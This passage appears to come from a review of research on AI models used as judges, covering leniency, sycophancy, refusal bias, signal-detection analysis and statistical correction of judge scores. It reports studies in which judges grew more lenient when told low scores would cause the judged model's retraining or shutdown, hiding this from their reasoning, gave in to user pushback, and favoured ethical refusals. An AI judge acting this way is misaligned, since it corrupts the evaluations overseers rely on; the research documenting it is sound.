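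Some of this leniency may come from errors in the official verdicts. If the marking program sometimes misread which option a solution had chosen, it might mark a correct solution as wrong, and a judge that rightly approved the solution would look lenient. Such errors could also explain why the three judges scored so similarly. They scored between 79.3% and 79.6% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test about how short passages continue, and about 88% on two sets of science questions. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense that the questions demand, but the judges were shown the answers.

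Instructions can change which answers weaker judges accept. When told to give partial credit and forgive minor errors, Llama 3.1 8B accepted more wrong answers, and its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%. The same instructions lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by only 0.1 points. Strict instructions could also reduce accuracy. Phi-4-mini's fell from 87.6% to 75.7% when it reasoned at length under strict instructions, because it began rejecting correct answers.

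A judge can be lenient even when a checklist breaks marking into smaller decisions. For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten points. Every answer contained a random selection of the points, and Zhu often replaced a missing point with a sentence on the same subject that said something different. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which points each answer contained.

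One question was how a refrigerator moves heat out of its interior. The judge correctly gave no credit for a point that the answer had backwards. But it credited the answer with saying that the refrigerant passes through an expansion valve, which the answer never mentioned.

The judge returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and scored them an average of 0.46 points out of ten too high. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from the answers (84 points) and withheld credit for 0.1% of the points present (one point).

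In this test, the judge was unlikely to make the opposite error of missing a point that an answer contained, because the answer stated it in the same sentence as the checklist. Real students paraphrase, so a judge might miss points in their answers that deserve credit. The errors were unevenly spread, and 46 of the 85 fell on three questions, so the average of 0.46 could change considerably with a different set of questions.

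Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar TNR in Zhu's study and the study of computer-use agents, at about 90% and 87%, but its TPR was 99.9% on Zhu's checklists and 80.9% on the agents' runs. It therefore looks lenient in Zhu's study and strict in the other. Whether a judge's scores are too high or too low depends on how much good work it rejects as well as how much bad work it approves.

### Reviews of scientific papers

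Peer review lets us compare model ratings with a large number of human ones, because the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. But peer review has no answer key, so a model that rates a paper higher than the human reviewers did isn't necessarily wrong.

In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had three models review 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The conference had rejected 100 of them, accepted 100 as posters and chosen 100 for talks. The researchers matched the three groups by topic and removed any mention of the decision from the papers. The table gives the median rating for each group on a scale from 0 to 10.

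| Reviewer | Rejected papers | Posters | Talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average for each paper) | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro rated rejected papers, posters and papers chosen for talks significantly higher than human reviewers did, and it gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8. The other two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did not differ significantly from the reviewers on rejected papers or posters, and they were harsher on the papers chosen for talks.

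Human ratings ran from 0 to 10, but none of the three models gave any paper a 0 or a 10. The models rated accepted papers above rejected ones but, unlike people, didn't distinguish posters from talks. The comparison favours people, because the conference bases its decisions partly on their ratings and because averaging several people's ratings allows finer distinctions than a single score from each model.

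Many reviewers use a model to help write a review instead of having it write the whole review. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR and two other machine-learning conferences. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. About 27% of reviews from the latest ICLR they studied exceeded this threshold.

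| ICLR 2024 and 2025 | Average rating, unassisted reviews | Average rating, assisted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted papers | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| Assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 |

Assisted reviews gave higher scores to both kinds of paper, by 0.25 points for unassisted papers and 0.63 for assisted ones. Once the researchers accounted for the quality of the papers, the larger gap no longer suggested that models favour writing by other models. Assisted reviews were more lenient towards weak papers in general, and a larger share of the assisted papers were weak. A judge with a low TNR has a similar effect, raising the scores of weak systems most.

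Some of this generosity may come from the reviewers, who were not randomly assigned to use a model. People who choose to use one may already be less thorough or less inclined to give harsh ratings. Sharma, Joachims and Dean also had models write entire reviews to see what models do alone. The ratings in these reviews were too tightly bunched to separate strong papers from weak ones. The models alone were also considerably more lenient than reviewers who used a model as an aid.

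The bias changed direction when the task was to recommend a decision. Senior reviewers at these conferences write a metareview, which weighs the individual reviews and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. For papers with the same scores, metareviews written with a model's help were more likely to recommend acceptance than those people wrote alone. Metareviews written entirely by a model tended to be harsher.

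## Whether lenient judging and agreeableness have the same cause

Lenient judges may have learned from preference tuning to agree with whatever they are shown, or they may approve bad answers because they miss the errors. If tuning is the cause, a judge should become more lenient when somebody seems to want its approval. If missed errors are the cause, a judge should be accurate when the errors are easy to find, however agreeable it is in conversation.

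### Discrimination and the bar

A judge can approve a bad answer because it can't tell that the answer is bad, or because it approves even answers that look doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two. Imagine that a judge forms an impression of each answer's quality, and that its impressions of good answers and of bad answers make two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The judge approves every answer whose impression is above some bar. Discrimination, $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, $c$, is how far the bar lies above the midpoint between the centres, so a lenient judge has a negative $c$. With approval of a good answer as the "hit", the standard formulas in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) become

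$$d' = z(\text{TPR}) - z(1 - \text{TNR}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{TPR}) + z(1 - \text{TNR})\right]$$

Here $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. It is 0 for 50% and 1.75 for 96%.

Jain and colleagues didn't calculate these quantities, but they reported the rates needed to do so for feedback on student programs. A judge with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, roughly typical of that study, has a discrimination of 1.751 − 0.674 = 1.08. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates of 83.8% and 53.5% give 0.986 + 0.088 = 1.07. The two judges distinguish good comments from bad about equally well, but the first accepts comments more readily.

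The table shows how such a judge performs at four thresholds, given that 92.4% of the comments were valid. The first and last rows are calculated from the formulas.

| Position of the bar | $c$ | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway between the curves | 0 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.45 | 83.8% | 53.5% | 81.5% |
| Typical judge | −1.21 | 96% | 25% | 90.6% |
| Highest accuracy | −2.32 | 99.8% | 4% | 92.5% |

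The typical judge could therefore reject about twice as many bad comments by raising its bar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's level, without getting better at spotting them. Errors in this feedback are also hard to find. Even with the bar midway, the judge would get three in ten verdicts wrong.

A low bar for approving feedback can have a cause other than agreeableness. A judge that expects most feedback to be sound and can't easily spot the exceptions will be right most often if it approves nearly everything. The typical judge would be more accurate with an even lower bar. The calculation shows that these judges have both a low bar and weak discrimination, but it doesn't show why their bar is low.

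*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) used judges to train other models and found a drawback to stricter judging. At the default threshold, the judges' rewards taught a model 7–19 wrong answers per 100 training questions. A much stricter threshold cut this to about one, but the model then withheld answers it knew on 20–44 of every 100 new questions.

The match between 1.08 and 1.07 is also less exact than it looks. If the typical judge's TPR were 98% instead of 96%, its discrimination would be 1.38. The curves may not have equal widths either. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking judges for graded verdicts and applying a range of thresholds, because comparing two judges at their default settings compares arbitrary points on two different curves.

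### Pressure from a user

The best evidence that agreeableness can change the standard a model uses to judge answers comes from *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025). Kim and Khashabi gave eight models multiple-choice questions, such as which fallacy someone commits by replying "Yeah, right" to an argument. They paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer from another model, including its reasoning. The model's own answer was right in about half of the pairs.

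In one condition, the user made the conflicting argument in their next message. In the other, the model saw the question and both answers in a single prompt and picked the one it judged more accurate. On average, the models adopted the conflicting answer 56.1% of the time when it came from the user and 43.6% of the time when they judged the two side by side.

| Model | Wrong argument accepted: from user | Wrong argument accepted: side by side | Right argument accepted: from user | Right argument accepted: side by side |
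|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 43% | 92% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 13% | 49% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 36% | 47% | 55% |
| Average of eight | 45% | 31% | 66% | 56% |

The same formulas work here if accepting a right argument counts as a hit and accepting a wrong one as a false alarm. Averaged over the eight models, discrimination was 0.64 in conversation and 0.68 side by side, while the threshold for accepting an argument was −0.19 in conversation and +0.19 side by side. So the models were about as good at telling right arguments from wrong ones in both conditions, but accepted both kinds more readily from a user. GPT-4o mini was the only model that accepted arguments less readily from a user.

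Other features of the conversation may explain part of the shift. The user's argument came last, and asking a model to reconsider suggests that its first answer was wrong. Comparing two challenges that gave an answer without reasoning avoids some of these problems. The models switched 24.1% of the time when formally asked to assess the answer, and 84.5% of the time when the user wrote "The answer should be C". Some models may have taken the second challenge as an instruction, but it's hard to see how missed errors could explain the 60-point gap.

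These results are weaker evidence about ordinary judges, because those usually read an anonymous answer and have no user to disagree with. Removing the user made most of the models less accepting. They still accepted 31% of the wrong arguments in side-by-side comparisons, which agreement with a user can't explain.

A judge might also be lenient toward the model it is judging. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three judges label 1,520 answers as safe or unsafe. Each judge then labelled all the answers three more times, each time with a different sentence about the consequences of the scores: low scores would lead to the model's retraining, low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or high scores would lead to its release to millions of users. The largest change was in DeepSeek-R1-32B, which flagged 33.1% of a set of borderline harmful answers without an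 added sentence and 23.3% with the sentence about release. It never mentioned the consequences in its written reasoning.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught judges to avoid conflict. But release to millions of people is a reason to be stricter, yet mentioning it made the judges more lenient in most cases, much as the threat of shutdown did. No condition added an irrelevant sentence, so any extra text might have had some effect. The judges also flagged fewer of the clearly harmless answers in most cases, which suggests that they raised their threshold for flagging answers in general. The experiment didn't compare judges with different training, so it can't show that tuning was responsible.

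### Flattery and apologies

Judges can also favour an answer because it agrees with the user. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* with their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. They distinguish errors, in which a judge lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, from biases, in which something irrelevant to quality changes the verdict. In one of their examples, a user believes that 0.11 is larger than 0.9. One reply corrects the user, and the other says "You are absolutely correct."

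For the sycophancy test, they took pairs of answers that people had already compared. A model rewrote the worse answer to be more sycophantic and the better one to be less so, and a stronger model checked that the better answer was still better. The score is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that became wrong:

| Judge | Sycophancy | Length | Formatting | Average of all biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
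| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.1% | 11.2% | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2% | 22.5% | 17.6% | 11.8% |
| o4-mini | 14.8% | 30.5% | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% | 41.2% | 22.4% | 22.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 39.7% | 66.0% | 41.1% | 35.2% |

Sycophantic wording affected all five judges, but length misled each of them more easily. The weaker judges' scores also reflect both bias and difficulty telling better answers from worse ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right about only 67% of the original pairs in the sycophancy test, so many of its correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses, which any rewording could reverse. Newer judges still have biases of this general kind. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), irrelevant cues changed 9.7 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the median 2026 judge, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o.

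Apologies can have a much larger effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, started with 2,303 pairs of answers to prompts about subjects such as misinformation and self-harm. In one test, eleven judges compared the safety of each answer with that of a copy that began "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then continued unchanged. One copy went on to supply tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The correct verdict in every case was a tie.

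Each score below is the share of comparisons the apologetic version won minus the share it lost. The last column comes from a more realistic test, in which the researchers added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much its win rate against another model changed.

| Judge | Net wins for the apology | Change in a model's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 points |
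| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 points |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 point |
| Command R | −49 | −8 points |

Safe refusals often begin with an apology, so a judge may have learned to treat apologies as a sign of safety. Tuning could well have produced this shortcut, but it is different from a reluctance to object, and apologizing has little to do with agreeing. The comparisons also measure which of two answers a judge prefers, and a judge can strongly prefer apologetic answers without approving too many answers overall.

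### Judges that favour refusals

A refusal is about the least agreeable reply a user can get. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) compared users' ratings of refusals with those of two model judges, using data from about 50,000 Chatbot Arena matchups. A classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite harm or morality, from technical ones, such as "I don't have access to real-time data".

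Ethical refusals won 8% of their comparisons with users, 31% with GPT-4o as the judge and 27% with Llama 3 70B. Part of this gap arises because the models declared far fewer ties, which raises every kind of answer's win rate. Leaving ties out gives a fairer comparison:

| Share of decided comparisons won | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusals | 14% | 38% | 32% |
| Technical refusals | 26% | 31% | 27% |

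The judges rated ethical refusals much higher than users did, but technical refusals only slightly higher. Pasch argues that the judges reward the cautious behaviour that developers trained into them. If so, tuning shapes their verdicts through harmlessness training, and in a direction that a general tendency to please users wouldn't predict.

The people voting had also just received the refusals, whereas the judges were bystanders. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) found that for about half of the models with precise estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. Human bystanders might therefore also be kinder to refusals than the people who receive them. However, judges don't always favour refusals. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that they tended to favour complying on prompts where human annotators disagreed about whether complying or refusing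 was better.

### Judges that are too strict

If tuning gave models a general tendency to approve, they should rarely be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to mark answers to real questions about South Korean fire-safety law, giving it the National Fire Agency's official answer to each question. Two of the researchers marked the same answers by hand and found 72% of them correct. GPT-4o wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly approved 0.9%, so it approved 85% of the correct answers (its TPR) and rejected about 97% of the incorrect ones (its TNR). It was this strict even though it was marking its own answers.

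Many of the wrong rejections involved short official answers. The judge often marked an answer wrong when it gave correct details that the official one left out. It treated the official answer as the standard and rejected departures from it, whereas a mostly agreeable judge would have accepted the extra detail.

GPT-4o was also one of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer-use agents, where it was lenient. The two results can be compared using the same formulas.

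| GPT-4o's task | TPR | TNR | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an agent finished | 96.8% | 69.0% | 2.35 | −0.68 |
| Marking legal answers | 85.0% | 96.8% | 2.89 | +0.41 |

The two studies may have used different versions of GPT-4o, and only the legal judge had an answer key. The legal judge's instructions also required answers to be "sufficiently comprehensive", which encourages strict grading. Still, a fixed tendency to approve answers can't easily explain why a model was lenient in one task and strict in the other.

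In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) made errors easy to find. An assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all of a user's requirements or failed one. The judge also saw customer reviews, which always included one that revealed any unmet requirement. Across 4,551 verdicts, five judges caught over 99% of the bad recommendations, and in 98% of those cases they named the unmet requirement. They weren't fooled by a false statement that the assistant had already checked it.

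Leniency disappeared once the evidence was in plain view, as the missed-error explanation predicts. But some judges also rejected good recommendations. As the assistant's account of its checks became more detailed, the share of good recommendations that the most affected judge rejected rose from 58% to 96%. Many of the reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, and labelling them reduced the problem without removing it. The two Claude models in the study barely changed. All five judges had instructions to act as independent reviewers and to remember that the assistant was sometimes wrong, so they may have been stricter than usual.

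Instructions can change how lenient a judge is. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), replacing a strict rubric with a lenient one changed between 32% and 70.5% of four judges' verdicts, and at least 99% of the changes were from "unsafe" to "safe". A judge's default leniency may therefore reflect the wording of its task as much as its training.

These results are hard to reconcile with a general habit of agreeing. Agreeableness probably makes judges more lenient when a user argues back, as it did for most of the models Kim and Khashabi tested. When judges grade anonymous work, missed errors and loose instructions seem to explain leniency better, although no experiment has yet ruled out a contribution from tuning.

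### Testing one model before and after tuning

No published study appears to have measured one model's leniency as a judge before and after preference tuning. JudgeBiasBench offers a partial substitute, because three of its reward models started from different versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Sycophantic wording reversed 18.8% of correct verdicts for the reward model built on the pretrained version, 19.8% for the one built on Meta's tuned version and 20.5% for the one built on Tülu 3, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. Each percentage is based on only about 240 to 250 correct verdicts, so the differences could easily be chance.

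Earlier tuning therefore seems to have made little difference to how much sycophantic wording affected the reward models' scores. But even the reward model built on the pretrained version had been trained on preference comparisons before the test, as all reward models are. The test also measures which answer a model scores higher, not whether it approves too many answers.

Pretrained models are difficult to test directly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared pretrained and tuned versions of the same models as judges. At 12 billion parameters, the pretrained version failed a basic check on all three tasks, while the tuned version passed. Models of this size apparently need further training before they can apply a rubric, so a change in their verdicts after that training could come from new skill as easily as from new agreeableness.

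A better comparison would start after SFT, when a model can already follow a judge's instructions. Researchers could use the versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 that Yang and colleagues tested for sycophancy. Each version would score the same 500 good and 500 bad answers from 0 to 100, and researchers would apply a range of thresholds to those scores to estimate discrimination and the bar separately. For a judge about as lenient as the typical judge in the student-feedback study, the margin of error on $c$ would be roughly 0.12, small enough to detect a shift about as large as the one between conversation and side-by-side judging.

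If the bar didn't move, however, the result would be ambiguous, because preference tuning made these models only slightly more sycophantic on some tests and less sycophantic on others. There may be little extra agreeableness to affect their verdicts. The researchers would need to create a larger difference. They could preference-tune one copy of the SFT model to agree with users' false claims and another to correct them, using the same prompts and pairs of answers with the labels swapped. Neither copy would see any judging tasks in training.

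If the agreeable copy then accepted answers more readily than the correcting copy, but told good answers from bad about equally well, agreeableness would be a cause of lenient judging. If the copies behaved very differently with users but judged answers alike, the two problems would have separate causes, at least in models of that size. The good answers in the test would matter as much as the bad ones, because the correcting copy might have learned to object to everything.

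## Correcting a model judge's scores

A lenient judge can still be useful if the developer knows how lenient it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes the strongest case for this view. In its method, people label a sample of answers as good or bad, the developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's error rates, and a short formula removes the bias from any number of further verdicts. Such corrections are most needed when the judge is weak or when its error rates differ between the systems being compared, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that they become unreliable in those cases.

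### Solving for the true rate

Rearranging the earlier formula for a judge's approval rate, $a = (1 - \text{TNR}) + (\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1)\,g$, gives the true share of good answers, $g$:

$$g = \frac{a + \text{TNR} - 1}{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR} - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

The lenient judge in the earlier example, with a TPR of 96% and a TNR of 25%, approved 85.5% of the answers from a system that was right half the time. The formula gives 0.105 / 0.21, or 50%, as it should. But developers have to estimate the TNR, and a small error in it changes the result a great deal:

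| Measured TNR | Corrected score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 34% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 30% | 60% |

The problem comes from the denominator, Youden's J, which is only 0.21 for this judge. Claude Opus 4.8's error rates when judging computer-use agents give a J of 0.80, and a five-point error in its true negative rate (TNR) would move the corrected score by only about three points.

### What human labels buy

To measure a TNR of 25% to within five points, people would have to label about 290 bad answers. In the student-feedback study, where 7.6% of the comments were bad, they would have to label about 3,800 randomly chosen comments to find that many.

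A developer with that many labels might not need the judge. If the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, and people label $m_1$ good and $m_0$ bad ones, the variance of the corrected score is roughly

$$\frac{(1-g)^2\,\text{TNR}(1-\text{TNR})/m_0 \;+\; g^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/m_1}{(\text{TPR}+\text{TNR}-1)^2}$$

The table applies this to 200 labels, half on good answers and half on bad, for a system that is right half the time.

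| Use of the 200 labels | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| Count the good answers and ignore the judge | ±7 points |
| Correct the lenient judge | ±22 points |
| Correct a judge with Claude Opus 4.8's rates | ±5 points |

Correcting the lenient judge's scores is much worse than not using the judge at all. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends labelling ten answers of each kind first, then spending the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most. For the lenient judge, an ideal split of the labels would cut the margin only from 22 points to about 21.

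The same paper works out when correcting a judge's scores is better than just counting its verdicts. If the judge's TPR and TNR are equal, both must be above about 85%, and correction still helps only when a system's true score is not too close to 0 or 100%. None of the seven judges the paper tested on Chatbot Arena votes was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. On Chatbot Arena, correction removed most of the bias, and its 95% intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate most competing models.

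### Vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues tried several remedies on the student feedback. The table shows, in percentage points, how far each method's estimate of the share of valid comments was from the experts' figure.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote of 14 judges | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repairing missing verdicts | 4.8 |
| Veto by any four judges, after the same repair | 2.8 |
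| Regression calibrated on five labelled models | 1.2 |

Much of the majority vote's error came from unusable verdicts. The judges initially failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, but matching misquoted comments and misspelt labels to the intended ones reduced this to 3.5%.

The veto rejects a comment if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. It caught more invalid comments than the majority vote did (a TNR of 30.9%, compared with 19.2%), but still let through more than two-thirds of them. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were accurate because wrong approvals and wrong rejections cancel out when about 94% of comments are valid, and the true share for most of these models is close to that. At the same error rates, a model whose comments were valid half the time would score 82%. Jain and colleagues also needed labelled data to find that four was the best threshold.

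The regression fits the approval formula to all 196 combinations of judge and feedback-writing model at once. It uses their approval rates to estimate 42 unknowns: the share of valid comments from each of the 14 models, and each judge's TPR and TNR. A penalty keeps the estimates close to the human labels. Without any labels, the regression's error was 15.8 points. With labels for one model's comments, its error matched the veto's.

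The final figure of 1.2 points makes the regression look better than it is. Calibration used five of the six labelled models and left only one for testing, so 1.2 is the average of six single errors, whereas the veto's 2.8 is the largest of six. The models were also so similar that guessing that each one matched the average of the other five, without using a judge, would have been off by only 2.3 points on average.

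### Error rates that change with the system

The regression and the correction formula both assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every system, but the veto's results suggest that they vary. Its overall error rates imply a score of 91.9% for GPT-4, the weakest of the six labelled models, which is 5.4 points too high. The veto's largest error was 2.8 points, so it must have rejected more of GPT-4's comments than its overall error rates imply.

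*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption directly. Fifteen models solved more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judged one another's solutions without an answer key. The judges' TNR fell substantially as the model being judged got stronger, while their TPR rose slightly. TPR was also higher on easy problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found a similar pattern in advanced mathematics, where GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors more easily in the work of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a judge whose TNR fell from 68% to 17% as the models it graded improved.

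A drop that large would badly mislead a developer who measured the judge on an old model and then corrected the score of a new one. Suppose both models are right 80% of the time and the judge's TPR is 96% for both. The judge approves 83.2% of the old model's answers and 93.4% of the new one's. If the developer uses the old model's TNR of 68% for both, the formula gives corrected scores of 80% and 96%. The two scores should be equal, but the correction widens the gap between them from 10 points to 16.

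Fiedler found an even worse case in real data. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Mistral's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
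| Uncorrected verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Formula, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using one set of error rates for both models made an already wrong result much worse. Separate rates removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. Only PPI++ got the direction right, and its interval still missed the true value.

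PPI++ starts from the share of good answers in a human-labelled sample of the system's own output. It then adjusts that share by a fraction of the difference between the judge's approval rate on all the answers and its rate on the labelled ones. A less informative judge has less influence on the estimate. For a system that is right half the time, 200 labels plus the lenient judge would give an estimate about as precise as 220 labels alone. If the judge had Claude Opus 4.8's error rates, the estimate would be about as precise as one from 555 labels.

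PPI++ needs a new labelled sample for every system. It can also go wrong if the share of good answers in the labelled sample differs from that in the full set, which doesn't affect the older formula. Labelling a random sample of the system's own answers avoids that problem, so PPI++ is the safer choice for anyone who can get the labels. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that if a judge is no more capable than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half. Developers of the strongest models often have no judge more capable than the model they are grading.

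### Juries whose errors coincide

A majority vote among several model judges is not a reliable substitute for this labelling, because the judges can make the same mistakes. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the judges had made independent mistakes at the same individual rates, the panel would have been right about 94% of the time. On two further datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points.

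A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth when their errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

With a correlation of 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 9 / 4.13, or 2.2, independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6. Weighting the votes more cleverly closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and a panel of independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

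Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors somewhat less correlated. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges, each a combination of model and prompt, to check product labels. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judges were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed each of its members.

Asking the same model repeatedly adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, model such a jury by giving each question its own probability, $q$, that a vote on it will be right. Across questions, $q$ follows a Beta distribution whose parameters depend on the judge's accuracy, $p$, and the correlation between its errors, $\rho$:

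$$q \sim \text{Beta}(ps,\ (1-p)s), \qquad s = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The jury's accuracy is the average chance that most of its votes are right. For three votes, this is the average of $3q^2 - 2q^3$, where $q$ is each vote's chance of being right. If a judge is right 70% of the time, three independent votes would raise that to 78.4%. With a correlation of 0.7 between votes, they raise it to only 70.4%, because $q$ is usually close to 0 or 1 and the votes nearly always agree.

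The estimated correlations were about that high or higher, at 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models on one benchmark. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The formula predicted the accuracy of every jury of this kind to within two percentage points.

Errors that judges share also limit what a veto can catch. All 14 judges missed the same 26% of the bad comments on student programs, so no voting rule could have caught those. Letting any single judge veto a comment would have caught the rest, but it could also have rejected up to 42% of the good comments, since the judges unanimously approved only 58%.

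### Prompts, scales and newer judges

Developers can also try to make the judge itself less lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort on 600 answers to very difficult exam questions, with the correct answers supplied. Accuracy varied little, from 92.7% to 98.3%, but the type of error depended on the prompt. With a minimal prompt, 81.3% of the judges' errors were approvals of wrong answers. A long prompt with detailed rules and examples reduced this to 52.4%. The longer prompt therefore mostly made the judges stricter rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Reasoning effort had almost no effect on accuracy or leniency.

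The choice of model mattered most. On answers nearly all the judges agreed about, every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a wrong approval, while every error by GPT-5.5 was a wrong rejection. Gemini may have been lenient because another Gemini model had written the answers. The accuracy figures are probably too high. The researchers treated a verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge designs agreed on it, so any mistake the judges shared would have counted as correct.

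Rating scales can introduce bias. When judges rated how toxic a sentence was, a scale from −3 to 3 produced ratings that were too high, perhaps because zero looked like "neutral" instead of the middle of the scale. Changing only the scale moved one judge's average by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the overall bias by 35% to 37%, more than the results on juries might suggest. Models often have opposite biases, which cancel in an average even if the models misjudge many of the same items. Any such change to a judge also changes its error rates, so a developer who corrects its scores has to measure those rates again.

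Newer judges have lost some biases and kept others. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared seven ordinary model judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Among the ordinary judges, swapping the order of two answers changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts beyond chance for the two from 2024, but at most six for each of the five from 2026. All five newer judges were still less likely to choose the better answer when it was padded. An emotional tone and invented citations also still swayed them. Penalizing answers for these citations may be reasonable, since some were implausible.

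The typed decision models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 judges, but they were more biased. All eight were sensitive to the order of the answers. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut the typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, though it may also have made some answers less clear. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging the probabilities removes the order bias by design, but doesn't correct the bias from tone.

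*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a more general remedy. Its method measures how far a judge's scores move when, for example, somebody reformats an answer. It then compresses the scores and adds random noise, so that such a change is unlikely to shift the results by more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers only the answers tested and biases no larger than those measured. It also covers stability rather than correctness, so a judge that approved every answer would meet it because its scores would never change.

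### Training against a judge

A judge's errors matter more when its scores serve as rewards, because the model in training can learn to cause them. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this by treating a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores, used those judges to train three other models, and had gpt-oss-120b grade the results.

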